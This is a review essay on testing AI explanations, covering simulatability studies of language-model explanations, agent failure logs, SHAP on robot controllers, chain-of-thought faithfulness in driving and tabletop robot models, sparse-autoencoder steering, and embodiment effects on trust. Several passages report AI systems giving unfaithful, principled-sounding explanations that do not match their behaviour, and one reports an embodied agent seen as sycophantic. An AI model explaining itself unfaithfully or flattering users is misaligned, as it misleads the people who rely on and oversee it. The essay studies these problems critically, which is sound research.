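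This matters for how to read *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, in which all the predictors were language models. It measured the explanations of 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from areas such as health, business and ethics. The two cases in a pair usually differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Its measure, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

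NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70 percent of the time without an explanation and 78 percent with it, the gain is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 27 percent. The 18 models' explanations scored between 11 and 37 percent. The same formula gives about 5 percent for Hong and Roth's human participants, but the comparison is rough because the tasks and models were different.

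The test also identifies explanations that sound principled but don't predict the model's behavior. GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Across the models, between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

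Explanations may stop helping when the material is messier, even if the predictors are language models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used transcripts of real model behaviour instead of tidy records, and found that two Qwen models' explanations did not help any of five predictors. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse, because the trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The paper suggests that its results may differ from the earlier one because the tasks were different.

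### Acting on an explanation

Someone may predict a system well and still not know what to do about it. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imaginary systems that recommended drug doses or placed students in computer science courses. Their catalogue links 12 kinds of information to 60 actions, such as opening a patient's record or calling a pharmacist. An evaluator can use the catalogue to state in advance what people should do with each part of an explanation, then watch whether they do it.

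The catalogue records what people looking at an unresponsive mock screen said they would do, so it can't show which information leads to good decisions. It also counts changes of belief as actions. One doctor said the information would increase their trust in the application, and added, "I know that's not an active verb." An evaluator who accepts that as a successful action is again measuring trust by asking people about it.

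Robots that learn from people allow a stricter test. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm explains which feature of a task it has learned too little about, such as how to behave around a person or a laptop. The researchers compare the demonstrations people give after this explanation with those they give after a bare request or after watching the robot fail. People who have understood the explanation should demonstrate the missing behaviour rather than repeat the whole task. The same test would work for an agent that learns from corrections, but a doctor usually can't retrain a program that estimates a patient's risk.

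### Moving the tests to another system

Prediction is a well-defined task for the risk program. The doctor predicts the score, or whether it will cross a threshold, and anyone can run the program to check. For the delivery robot, the evaluator first has to decide what counts as a correct prediction. The nurse probably only needs to know the corridor, but someone walking beside the robot needs to know which side it will pass on. The evaluator also has to describe the situation, because even a nurse who understands the robot perfectly will predict the wrong corridor if nobody mentions the bed blocking the usual one.

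Gebellí and colleagues avoided much of this by asking about the robot's fixed rules. Some of their questions, such as how the robot recognises a closed door, tested whether people knew its mechanism more than whether they could predict what it would do. Changed cases seem especially suitable for robots, since people surveyed about household robots by Wachowiak and colleagues cared most about how a robot would handle difficult hypothetical situations.

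Understanding is harder to measure for long agent runs. Someone who can predict each step of a ten-step run with 90 percent accuracy will get the whole run right only about 35 percent of the time, if the errors are independent. Randomness also limits what anyone can predict. If the flight agent keeps to the noon limit in 70 of 100 runs of the same request, no traveller can predict the outcome of single runs correctly more than 70 percent of the time on average. An explanation that raises the traveller's accuracy from 60 to 65 percent then has a normalised gain of 0.05 / 0.40, or 12.5 percent, even though it achieved half of the possible improvement. An evaluator would need to run the agent many times to find the highest accuracy possible. Asking the traveller about a single decision, such as whether the agent will check with them before it cancels the old booking, would often be more useful.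 Acceptance and rejection are also still meaningful at that point, because once the agent has paid for a flight, the traveller can reject it only by asking for a refund.

Changing a few words in a trust questionnaire to suit another kind of AI system can change what it measures. *The Effect of Anthropomorphism on Trust in an Industrial Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) used a three-part scale covering the robot's motion and pickup speed, safe co-operation, and the reliability of the robot and its gripper. A researcher adapting it for a chatbot would have to drop the gripper items. The safety items could stay, but participants would answer them with bad advice or leaked data in mind instead of crushed fingers.

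Researchers often check an adapted scale by testing whether people's answers to its items rise and fall together. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) reworded two robot trust scales and found high consistency for both (0.89 and 0.95, where 1 is the maximum). But a scale can be just as consistent while measuring something other than trust, such as how much people liked the robot.

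Scharowski and colleagues examined the trust scale that researchers use most often for AI, which was made for automation. It has seven items about trust and five about distrust, and many studies reverse the distrust items and average all twelve into one score. In an experiment with 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems, the answers fitted two separate scales, one for trust and one for distrust, much better than a single scale running from distrust to trust. On a seven-point version, a nurse who gives a robot 6 on every trust item and 6 on every distrust item gets an average of 4.3, close to the 4 of a colleague who has no opinion. The first nurse may have good reasons for both answers. The robot might, for instance, always be right about obstacles but be unreliable about arrival times.

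The timing of a questionnaire also matters. The 2023 survey by Wachowiak and colleagues cites a literature review which found that people tend to start with low trust in robots and gain it with experience, whereas trust in AI without a body often starts high and then falls. A trust questionnaire given to robot and chatbot users on their first day would therefore tend to favour chatbots more than one given later.

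## Whether explanations stay accurate when the method moves

People can understand an explanation and still be misled if it is wrong about the system. Suppose the delivery robot reports that a linen cart is in its way when its planner was reacting to a reflection in a glass door. The nurse will move the cart, and the robot will take the long way round again. Moving an explanation method to a new system can introduce this kind of error without warning, because most methods return an answer whether or not they suit the system.

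### From single predictions to whole runs

In February 2026, Chaduvula and colleagues compared attribution with a method made for agents. They first tested attribution on the kind of system it was built for, using two programs that decide whether a job advert is for an IT job. One adds up weights for words and word pairs, and the other is a small neural network. They used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well the words kept their order of importance after small changes to the adverts. It is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the new order is unrelated to the old one. With five words, swapping the first and second gives 0.9, and swapping the first and third gives 0.6. The correlation was 0.86 for the program that adds up weights and 0.61 for the neural network.

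These figures measure stability, which is different from faithfulness. A procedure that ranked the words alphabetically would be almost perfectly stable but would reveal nothing about the program. Low stability doesn't necessarily mean an explanation is inaccurate either, because if the neural network relies on different words after a small change to the advert, an accurate explanation has to change too.

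For the agents, the researchers collected logs from two sets of tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini handled 50 airline customer-service requests with tools for searching, rebooking and cancelling, and GPT-4.1 attempted 33 web tasks. GPT-5 then read each log and marked whether the agent had violated any of six requirements, without being told whether the run had succeeded. The airline results follow.

| Requirement violated | Failed runs | Successful runs |
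|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the state of the task | 53% | 19% |
| Acting in line with the user's goal | 63% | 42% |
| Following a coherent plan | 21% | 13% |
| Noticing errors and recovering | 68% | 68% |
| Choosing the right tool | 26% | 29% |
| Using tools correctly | 32% | 45% |

The gap is largest for state-tracking errors, in which the agent's notes no longer match the task, as when the flight agent lost the noon limit. Runs without such an error succeeded 73.5 percent of the time and runs with one 37.5 percent, a drop of 36 percentage points. Chaduvula and colleagues summarise this as a 49 percent reduction in the probability of success, which is a relative figure. "Reduction" also suggests that the errors caused the failures. They may have, but a difficult request could also make an agent both lose track and fail.

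The sample is small, and the reported figures are slightly inconsistent. The percentages fit 19 failed runs (10 with a state-tracking error) and 31 successful ones (6 with an error), but the paper's table lists 22 failures and 28 successes. If the first counts are right and state tracking had nothing to do with failure, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. Across the six requirements, the chance that at least one shows such a gap is roughly 15 percent.

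The web tasks provide even less evidence, because only two of the 33 runs succeeded. The judge found a poor choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success, so the paper reports the ratio of the failure rate to the success rate for this error as infinite. Two runs picked at random from the 33 would both be free of this error about 29 percent of the time.

To apply attribution to the airline runs, Chaduvula and colleagues gave each run six yes-or-no labels, one for each requirement. They trained a simple statistical model to predict success from these labels and applied SHAP to that model. Acting in line with the user's goal had the most influence on the predictions (0.47), followed by state tracking and correct tool use (both about 0.42). They concluded that attribution can summarise what tends to go with failure across many runs but can't reliably locate what went wrong in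 a single run.

That conclusion is plausible, but this experiment could hardly have produced any other. The researchers applied SHAP to a model of the judge's labels, not to the agent. The labels don't include the individual steps, so no method could have used them to find the step where a run went wrong. The judge had the whole log. To compare the two methods directly, researchers could plant a known fault in some runs, for instance by deleting the noon limit from the agent's notes at step 3, and then give both methods the same material to find it.

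The judge's accuracy is also uncertain. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that its labels are partly subjective and support mainly correlational conclusions. The judge wasn't given the outcomes, but it could probably infer many of them from the logs, and it may have searched more closely for mistakes in runs that seemed to have failed. The best reason to doubt step-by-step attribution for agents is therefore still structural, since a score for step 5 can't show that a limit disappeared at step 3.

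### Attribution for robot controllers

Attribution appears to suit a robot's controller better than a flight agent. At each moment, the controller turns sensor readings into a motor command, which an engineer can treat as a single prediction and explain with SHAP. Researchers have done this with controllers trained by reinforcement learning, but Beechey and colleagues found that these researchers often mixed up what they were explaining. Chaduvula and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Engelhardt and colleagues, which tested SHAP's reliability in reinforcement learning, as evidence that SHAP has limits for finding causes.

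One difficulty is that SHAP has to fill in missing inputs. Suppose the delivery robot has a laser and a camera that both detect whether the corridor is blocked and always agree. The corridor is blocked half the time, and the controller uses only the laser. When the robot turns away from a blocked corridor, SHAP's scores depend on how the engineer replaces a reading that the calculation leaves out.

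| Replacement for a missing reading | Laser's score | Camera's score |
|---|---|---|
| A reading from some other moment, picked at random | 0.5 | 0 |
| A reading that agrees with the other sensor | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first option gives the right answer, but it requires the engineer to run the controller on contradictory readings, such as a laser that detects a cart and a camera that shows an empty corridor. A neural network may react oddly to combinations that were not in its training data, and the scores would then partly describe behaviour that never occurs in the hospital. The second option avoids impossible combinations but gives half the credit to a sensor that the controller ignores.

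Patient records have the same problem, since age and blood pressure tend to rise together. It is probably worse for robots, because engineers deliberately give them overlapping sensors and each position follows closely from the one before, so a much larger share of random combinations of readings and positions is impossible. But an explanation that attributes a robot's turn to its camera is simple to test by covering the camera and seeing whether the robot still turns.

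### From written reasons to movement

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) summarise tests of this reasoning. In early studies, researchers altered the reasoning or cut it short, and showed that plausible reasons need not reflect how the model reached its answer. Later researchers found such unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use and warned that many of the tests are poor at identifying causes.

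Some vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movement, now write a chain of thought before they move. Foutter and colleagues distinguish whether this reasoning improves the robot's performance from whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the robot chose its action. A model driving a car might write that a fallen tree blocks its lane, that the next lane is clear, and that it will therefore change lanes. If this reasoning is faithful, the car should stay in its lane when someone removes the tree from the image.

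They defined a very strict standard of faithfulness, in which each stage depends only on the stage before it:

π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

Here o is the camera image, z₁ the written description of the scene, z₂ the justification, z₃ the chosen manoeuvre and a the car's path. If an engineer changes z₃ from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right even if the image calls for keeping its lane. This seems too strict a test of an explanation's quality. The words "turn right" don't give the position of the kerb, so a car that steered by them alone would soon hit it. A more reasonable test would require the text to determine the manoeuvre, while the camera supplies the details.

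Editing the text in this way is impractical during training, so Foutter and colleagues trained a second model to check whether the stages are consistent with each other. They note that consistency is necessary but not sufficient, since a car could choose its path straight from the image and still produce a consistent explanation. Training with this check raised their faithfulness score by 4 and 18 percent over two other training methods. The car also responded 1.6 times as much as a leading model to rare, artificially altered scenes. This result is more convincing because it measures what the car did and not only how consistent its text was.

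A robot's words and movements can also differ because the robot fails to carry out its plan. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines the gap as one between the written plan and the physical outcome of the robot's actions. By that definition, a robot that plans to pick up a cup and then drops it has a gap, even if the plan guided its arm. The plan would then be a faithful explanation of the movement but an inaccurate prediction of the outcome.

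### When the text steers the robot

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four driving models and recorded how far the planned path moved. In some edits, they reversed the decision, so that a note about stopping for a pedestrian became a note that the way was clear. In others, they inserted a decision from a different scene, deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. Because a model may react to any change in wording, they also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect:

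effect of meaning = shift after the edit − shift after the paraphrase

If a reversed decision moved the path by 0.5 metres and a paraphrase moved it by 0.2, the change in meaning would account for 0.3 metres. Manalu and colleagues found that changes in meaning had little effect compared with blanking out the cameras, across different benchmarks and model designs.

Blanking the cameras gives a rather large shift to compare against, since a car that can't see may plan almost any path. A more informative comparison would be how far the path would have moved if the car had obeyed the edited text. The researchers also edited the scene, erasing objects that three of the models had named in their reasoning, along with the objects' shadows and reflections, and ran the models again on the 425 altered cases. If a pedestrian was erased, a model could stop mentioning the pedestrian but still brake, or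 drive on while still citing the pedestrian. Overall, the researchers judged the link between reasoning and driving to be weak.

A simulated robot arm produced nearly the opposite result. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave a model called DeepThinkVLA the wrong instruction for tabletop tasks, but replaced its reasoning with what it would have written for the correct instruction. This raised its success rate by 47.8 percentage points, recovering about 56 percent of the success lost to the wrong instruction. The rate was still 38.0 points lower than with the correct instruction, though the researchers had predicted a gap of only 5 to 15 points. The instruction therefore clearly influenced the arm in ways that bypassed the reasoning.

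The tasks probably account for much of the difference between the two studies. A road scene largely determines what a car should do, with or without a written reason. In the tabletop tasks, ten different goals share the same scene, so the robot can't tell from the camera whether to turn on the stove or move the bowl. Trinh and colleagues found that, of four groups of tasks, altered reasoning did the most damage in this one, the only group in which language alone sets the goal.

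Studies of the instructions support the same conclusion. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave the robot model π0.5 an empty instruction. Its success rate fell from 93 to 6 percent on tasks where several goals were possible, but only from 91 to 32 percent where the scene provided more clues. When they told it not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts.

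The model's design also matters. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) found that written reasoning strongly influences a robot's decision if the designers place it between seeing and acting, and that this placement can make stronger models perform worse. Making the explanation faithful can thus make the robot less capable. In *Fast ECoT* (2025), researchers stopped a robot's reasoning after each step and measured how much its action differed from the one it took after the full text. Even with no reasoning, the action was fairly close, possibly because the original model had learned to act without any. This test shows whether the later text affects the action, but not whether the robot responds to the text's meaning.

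This suggests that the delivery robot's written reason for going to the ward instead of the laundry may well be faithful, since only the request determines which of the two it should go to. Its written reason for swerving round a cart is more suspect, because the camera alone provides enough information to swerve.

### Tools for reading a network's internals

Written reasons are unnecessary if researchers can read the causes of behaviour directly from the network. One tool for this, which they developed mainly on language models, is the sparse autoencoder. Each layer of a network passes on a long list of numbers, called an activation. A single number in the list usually has no clear meaning, because the network represents more things than it has numbers and spreads each of them over several. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite the activation as a sum of a few meaningful parts, called features:

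x ≈ b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + α_m u_m

Here x is the activation, b is a fixed starting point, each u is the direction of one feature, and each α is how strongly that feature is active. Training adjusts the directions to keep this total small:

(error in rebuilding x)² + λ · (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_m)

The second term penalises the use of many features, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. In a small example, the activation is (1.2, 1.6), the starting point is zero and the three available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two can rebuild the activation exactly with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, which add up to 2.8. The third can do it alone with a strength of 2. The penalty is smaller for the single feature, so training favours it. If that feature is active whenever a robot closes its gripper, a researcher can name it "closing the gripper".

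A name given this way records only that two things happen together. To find out whether the network uses the feature, researchers steer it by forcing it to be active and watching what the system does. In language models, this can change the text they produce in a targeted way.

### What carried over to robots

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues warn in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* that findings from language models "do not trivially transfer" to robot models, which handle several kinds of input and often use a different type of network to produce movement. The basic approach has still carried over fairly well. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, researchers related activity inside two robot models to words, found internal directions that correspond to concepts such as speed, and used those directions to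 steer a simulated robot and a physical arm.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to π0.5 and another robot model, OpenVLA. They could interpret 95 of 120 randomly sampled features (79 percent). One feature was active when the gripper was above an object and about to grasp it. When they forced it to stay active, the arm moved to the object and hovered there without picking it up. Another was active while the robot carried something, and steering it made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination.

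However, most features were tied to particular training episodes or scenes. An automatic classifier labelled 89 percent of features as memorised in this way for π0.5 trained on a large and varied dataset, 97 percent for a version trained on a smaller one, and over 99 percent for OpenVLA. These percentages are uncertain because the classifier was trained on only 30 hand-labelled examples for each dataset. A memorised feature can be easy to interpret and still make a poor explanation. If it shows only that the robot's situation resembles one training video, nobody can use it to predict what the robot will do in a new kitchen.

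Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, argue that the high share of memorised features depends on how Swann and colleagues set up the tool. Swann and colleagues averaged all the activations for a camera frame, including those for the image, the instruction and the coming action, whereas Ahmed and colleagues kept these separate. They also listed possible feature names in advance and kept a name only if it was right at least 90 percent of the time on new runs, which is a better test than looking at the examples that inspired it. Many names passed, including some on a task that the autoencoder had not been trained on. The two results are compatible, since thousands of features can include many general ones and still be mostly memorised.

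### What had to be rebuilt

Researchers interpret a feature in a language model by reading the text that activates it. Swann and colleagues had to use recordings of whole episodes instead, and look for features that activate at the same event, such as a grasp, in different scenes. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) likewise relates features to events in the robot's behaviour.

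The way a robot model outputs actions also makes it more sensitive to small errors. Grant and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, which captured 87 to 96 percent of the variation, but the robot failed every task unless they made the replacement in the last layer. OpenVLA divides each part of a movement into 256 possible values and chooses one, so a small error can make it choose the wrong value. It makes seven choices in a row for every action. If each were right 90 percent of the time, fewer than half of the actions would be entirely right. With a version of the model that outputs continuous numbers, the robot succeeded 99.2 percent of the time.

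Even among robot models, a setting that works for one can make another fail. Grant and colleagues trained some autoencoders on the separate activations for each part of the upcoming movement and others on the average of those activations. They then replaced the model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions and measured how often the robot still succeeded.

| Robot model | Success with separate activations | Success with averaged activations |
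|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |

On π0.5, the averaged version had a reconstruction error of at most 5 percent, which is low by the usual measure, but the network no longer worked with the reconstruction inserted. An engineer who checked only the error would have missed this failure. The result also depends on how the reconstruction is inserted, and a different method removed the collapse on OpenVLA-OFT.

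The features don't carry over between models either. Each autoencoder learns its own set, so an engineer who has named the features in one robot model has to start again with the next. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) notes that comparing features between robot designs is difficult because the parts of their networks don't correspond.

### Names that are right but mislead

Ahmed and colleagues found the most striking problem when they steered the same kinds of feature in two models. In OpenVLA, 12 of 14 features named after a direction of movement worked as their names implied. Forcing one of these on raised the share of steps in that direction from at most 25 percent to at least 92 percent. In π0.5, they forced on a feature that was reliably active when the arm was about to move in one direction, and the share of steps in that direction fell from 36 to 6 percent. Forcing on random features gave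 48 percent.

Ahmed and colleagues don't consider the name wrong, because the feature does accompany the movement and affect it. They attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions. But someone who reads "the arm moved right because its move-right feature was active" will expect more activity to move the arm further right, which is true for one robot and false for the other.

A network can also contain information that it barely uses. Grant and colleagues found that, in every robot model they studied that had a language input, a simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from the later layers with over 99 percent accuracy, even on tasks where changing the instruction made little difference to the robot's behaviour.

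They also found that an internal pattern may represent something narrower than it appears to. They recorded π0.5's activity while a physical arm put a soft toy in a bowl, then replayed that activity while the arm was supposed to stack blocks. In 18 of 26 attempts, the arm went for the toy. When they replayed activity from block stacking during the toy task, the arm stacked the blocks in all 26 attempts. But when they moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres and replayed the recording, the arm went to the old position in all 50 attempts and closed its hand on empty air or on another block. Without the replay, it went to the object's new position. The replayed activity therefore represented a place to reach for rather than the task of fetching the toy.

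An explanation that accurately reports internal activity may still get the failure wrong. Ahmed and colleagues had a language model write short notes on failed runs, using only a record of which named features were active. On OpenVLA, 85 to 89 percent of its answers about what the robot had done matched the record, but the notes identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. Ahmed and colleagues think the record lacked features for some task stages. The similarity score that Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues used for their reworded robot logs has a related limit, since it can't show whether a log contained the cause of a slow run in the first place.

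### Changing the supposed cause

Each of these explanations is a claim about what caused the system's behaviour. An evaluator can test it by changing the supposed cause, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and checking whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies.

| Explanation | Change to make | Expected result if it is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| The flight agent bought a late flight because it lost the noon limit at step 3 | Put the limit back in its notes before step 4 | It buys a flight that lands before noon |
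| The car slowed down because of a pedestrian | Remove the pedestrian from the images | It keeps its speed |
| The arm moved right because a certain feature was active | Force that feature on at other times | It moves right more often |

The change needs a comparison, because almost any disturbance can affect a system. Manalu and colleagues used paraphrases as the comparison. Grant and colleagues inserted random activity of the same strength as their recordings. The random activity made the physical arm perform the recorded task in only 1 of 48 attempts, which is good evidence that the content of the recordings mattered, not just the disturbance.

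A lack of change is harder to interpret. When Grant and colleagues switched off single features, 28 to 92 percent of feature-task combinations showed no effect, depending on the model. Many of those features may be irrelevant, but networks often represent the same thing more than once, so another feature can take over. Similarly, moving the linen cart won't change the delivery robot's route if a bed also blocks the corridor. The evaluator has to remove both, then put each back separately.

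Tests should also make the change in the system that people will use. Ahmed and colleagues steered features only in simulation, and Grant and colleagues' physical tests covered one robot model and one pair of tasks. For a hospital, wheeling the linen cart away and sending the robot to the ward again is the most relevant test and one of the easiest.

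## Whether a physical body changes the effect of an explanation

An accurate explanation may affect people differently depending on what delivers it. The delivery robot, an animated character on the ward's computer or a text message could inform the nurse that the fire door is locked. If the robot's version works better, the reason might be its voice, its face, its movements or its presence in the room. An experiment that compares a talking robot with a text message can't show which of these is responsible. A good comparison also has to measure comprehension separately from liking and compliance.

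### Learning to run a power plant

Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2024), in *Let people fail!*, gave people spoken explanations from either a computer or a humanoid robot. Of the 55 participants, 22 worked with a computer, 22 with the robot iCub, and 11 without help. They had to work out how to run a simulated nuclear power plant, and nobody told them its goals or rules. They had 30 minutes to practise, using 12 actions such as moving rods or adding water. Those with the computer or robot could press one button to ask what it would do next and another to ask why. Everyone then had 10 minutes to run the plant as well as possible, and afterwards took a test on how it works.

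The advice came from a decision tree, which chooses an action by checking one condition after another. The agent explained its choice by quoting one of the conditions it had checked, so the explanations were faithful by design. Matarese and colleagues compared two ways to pick the condition. Suppose the tree checks the temperature, then the pressure, then the water level, and recommends adding water. The user is about to lower a rod instead, which the tree would have recommended if the water level had been higher. A classical explanation cites the most important condition not yet mentioned, perhaps the temperature, even though the result of that check is the same for both actions. A contrastive explanation cites the low water level, because the paths to the two actions separate at that check.

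With the computer, people who received contrastive explanations made decisions faster than those who received classical ones, so they completed more actions in the practice period. With the robot, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to decision speed.

The robot had more influence than the computer in one condition, when people asked why and got a contrastive explanation. They switched from their own choice to the agent's on 65 percent of moves with the robot and 47 percent with the computer (p = 0.038). When people asked what the agent would do but not why, its body made no significant difference. The paper also states that people relied on the robot more with contrastive explanations than with classical ones, but it reports no test of that comparison.

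Even this result is fairly weak. With two kinds of question and two kinds of explanation, there were at least four comparisons between robot and computer. If there were no real effect, the chance of finding at least one difference this strong would be roughly 14 percent. The groups also took part in different countries, the computer group in Germany and the robot group in Italy. Matarese and colleagues suspect that the Germans knew slightly more about nuclear power, which would have given them more reason to keep their own choices. The two groups also heard slightly different explanations, because a contrastive explanation depends on what the user was about to do. The contrastive explanations mentioned temperature 15 percent of the time with the robot and 7 percent with the computer.

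Following the advice more often did not lead to more learning. Test scores did not differ significantly between the robot and the computer, or between the two kinds of explanation. People who had worked without help scored highest. Their scores were significantly higher than those of both computer groups and the robot group with contrastive explanations, but not significantly higher than those of the robot group with classical ones. During practice, they had tried more actions and damaged the plant more often, partly because they spent no time waiting for answers. This fits the view of Pafla and colleagues that people come to understand a system by acting on it.

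The test covered the power plant, so it measured whether the explanations taught people the task, not whether people understood the agent that gave them. The decision tree also ran the plant very well, which made its advice worth following, so the study can't show whether the robot's influence amounted to overreliance.

### Gaze from a screen and from a robot

A robot can also use its body to signal things it doesn't say. Campos and Adorno (2024), in *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications*, tested such signals in two experiments. In the first, 26 people worked with an animated face on a screen. They pointed to coloured boxes in a set order and then counted objects in pictures. In the second, 25 people worked with NAO, a small humanoid robot, and placed coloured blocks in an order they had briefly seen. Each person tried one version of the agent that used only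 explicit communication, such as speech, sounds and text, and another that also looked towards the right box or block and showed emotions.

The extra cues probably led people to rate both agents as more likeable, sociable and transparent. The transparency rating measures how informed people felt, based on their agreement with statements such as "I understood NAO". The cues had no clear effect on how long the tasks took. They reduced errors with the robot, but only on a hard version of the task, which showed eight colours for two seconds instead of four colours for four seconds. Campos and Adorno's analysis gives a probability of about 97 percent that this reduction was more than negligible.

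The robot was looking at the correct blocks, though, so its gaze revealed the answer. The lower number of errors shows that people could read and use its gaze, but not that they understood why the robot did anything. A lamp above the right blocks might have helped just as much.

Campos and Adorno then compared the screen agent with the robot, using only the four-colour tasks. They found no clear difference in time or errors. When the agents used gaze and expressions, people rated the robot as much more transparent and found it more efficient to work with. When the agents used only explicit communication, people probably found the screen agent more efficient to work with. This suggests that a robot may gain little from its body if it communicates only explicitly.

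But the two experiments also had different participants and different tasks, pointing at boxes in one and moving blocks in the other. People rated the screen agent only after they had also done the counting task, which many found confusing. The screen agent's expressions were easier to read, but the robot's gaze was clearer because it turned a physical head towards objects that were well placed for it. A better-placed screen might have removed some of the robot's advantage.

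### Virtual characters that present attributions

An attribution is a set of scores, so a designer can choose any kind of speaker to present it. In *Let me explain!* (Weitz, Schiller and colleagues, 2020), 60 people said ten English words to a speech recogniser, which displayed its guess with a LIME heatmap. The heatmap covered a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, with green areas supporting the guess and red areas counting against it. One group saw only the heatmap. The other three also received comments from an agent called Gloria, such as which speech sound had most favoured the guess. Gloria appeared as written text to one group, as a voice to another, and as a talking, gesturing 3D character to the third.

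Average trust in the system was 4.48 with the heatmap alone, 4.89 with text, 5.12 with the voice and 5.42 with the character. Weitz and colleagues tested for and found an upward trend across the four groups, but this doesn't show that each step increased trust. With 15 people in each group, the gap between the voice and the character could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.28, calculated from the published averages and spreads). Adding text to the heatmap also gave people more information, so the difference between those two groups can't count as an effect of a human-like presenter.

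Every group used the same speech recogniser, which was bound to fail on two of the ten words because they were missing from its training data. The higher trust therefore did not reflect a better system. The groups' ratings of the heatmaps did not differ significantly. Nobody had to predict how the recogniser would handle a new word, so the experiment supports a claim about trust but not about comprehension.

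Text can have a similar effect without a character. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people saw explanation graphics with and without text written by a language model. The text raised their perceived understanding by 0.35 points and their perceived trust by 0.26, both on five-point scales. The gains were largest for people who had seen the fewest such explanations before. Some of Gloria's effect may have come from putting a difficult picture into words.

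### Robots in the room

Much of the research on physical presence is not about explanations. The review *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) cites studies in which children felt more empathy for a physical robot than for an on-screen version, and in which people rated a physical robot and their interactions with it more positively. Its findings on trust are mixed, with some studies finding no significant difference between a robot and a virtual version of it, or between a robot and a smart speaker. *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports that earlier work found more engagement, enjoyment and trust with physical robots, but adds that people's preferences also depend on the task.

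The best evidence of an effect on learning comes from a study by Leyzberg and colleagues, described in the 2026 review. Students learned more from a personalised robot tutor in the room than from a virtual tutor or a voice alone, although what they understood better was again the subject and not the robot. Matarese and colleagues found no such advantage, perhaps because their robot only answered questions and did not teach. *Advancing Education through Tutoring Systems* (2025), another review, reports that robots are better for motivation and engagement, but that tutoring software is better at adapting to what a student knows. A developer who wants to improve comprehension might reasonably choose the software.

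Replacing a robot with an on-screen character changes both the body's design and its physical presence. Showing the same robot over live video would remove only its presence. Many robot explanation studies, including the online test of legible motion, used recorded video. Their results apply to a robot's appearance and movement, and may not hold for someone standing next to it.

### The same language model with and without a body

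Language models make it easier to compare a robot with a computer, because the same model can supply the words for both. In *Does Embodiment Still Matter?*, Biswas and Murray ran the same Llama model in the humanoid robot Pepper and on a laptop, with synthetic speech in both. All 32 participants tried both and preferred the robot. They also rated its answers as more relevant and said they understood them better. Since the same model produced the answers, liking the robot probably influenced how people judged what it said. If so, people answering a questionnaire would report understanding a robot's explanations better even when those explanations were no clearer.

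*Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-week study of students who did daily therapy exercises at home. GPT-3.5 led the exercises, either through a small crocheted robot (14 students) or as a chatbot (12 students). The share of replies that disclosed intimate opinions or feelings rose from 27 to 42 percent with the robot and fell from 20 to 12 percent with the chatbot. The share that showed active engagement rose from 84 to 90 percent with the robot and fell from 79 to 69 percent with the chatbot. The robot read the model's messages aloud, so its voice may account for part of the difference. The gap between the two groups was much smaller on the first day, so a single session could have understated the difference.

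Other experiments found lower ratings for embodied agents. *To Embody or Not* (Wang, Quek and colleagues, 2026) found that people in a cooperative task rated a language-model agent as more competent when it had no body or visual form, and many thought the embodied version was more sycophantic. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) reports slightly lower ratings for a virtual human than for a voice alone. Average trust was 7.05 out of 10 for the virtual human and 7.5 for the voice, and average perceived effectiveness was 7.2 for the virtual human and 8.15 for the voice. These are simple averages without a statistical test, but they do not support the idea that adding a face always helps.

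A body can also make mistakes do more damage to trust. In a study described on Robohub, 50 people made decisions with the robot Pepper, which sometimes interrupted them or pushed illogical suggestions. Its errors made people more suspicious when it gestured, nodded and made eye contact than when it stayed still. Their suspicion could help them reject bad advice, but could also make them doubt good advice.

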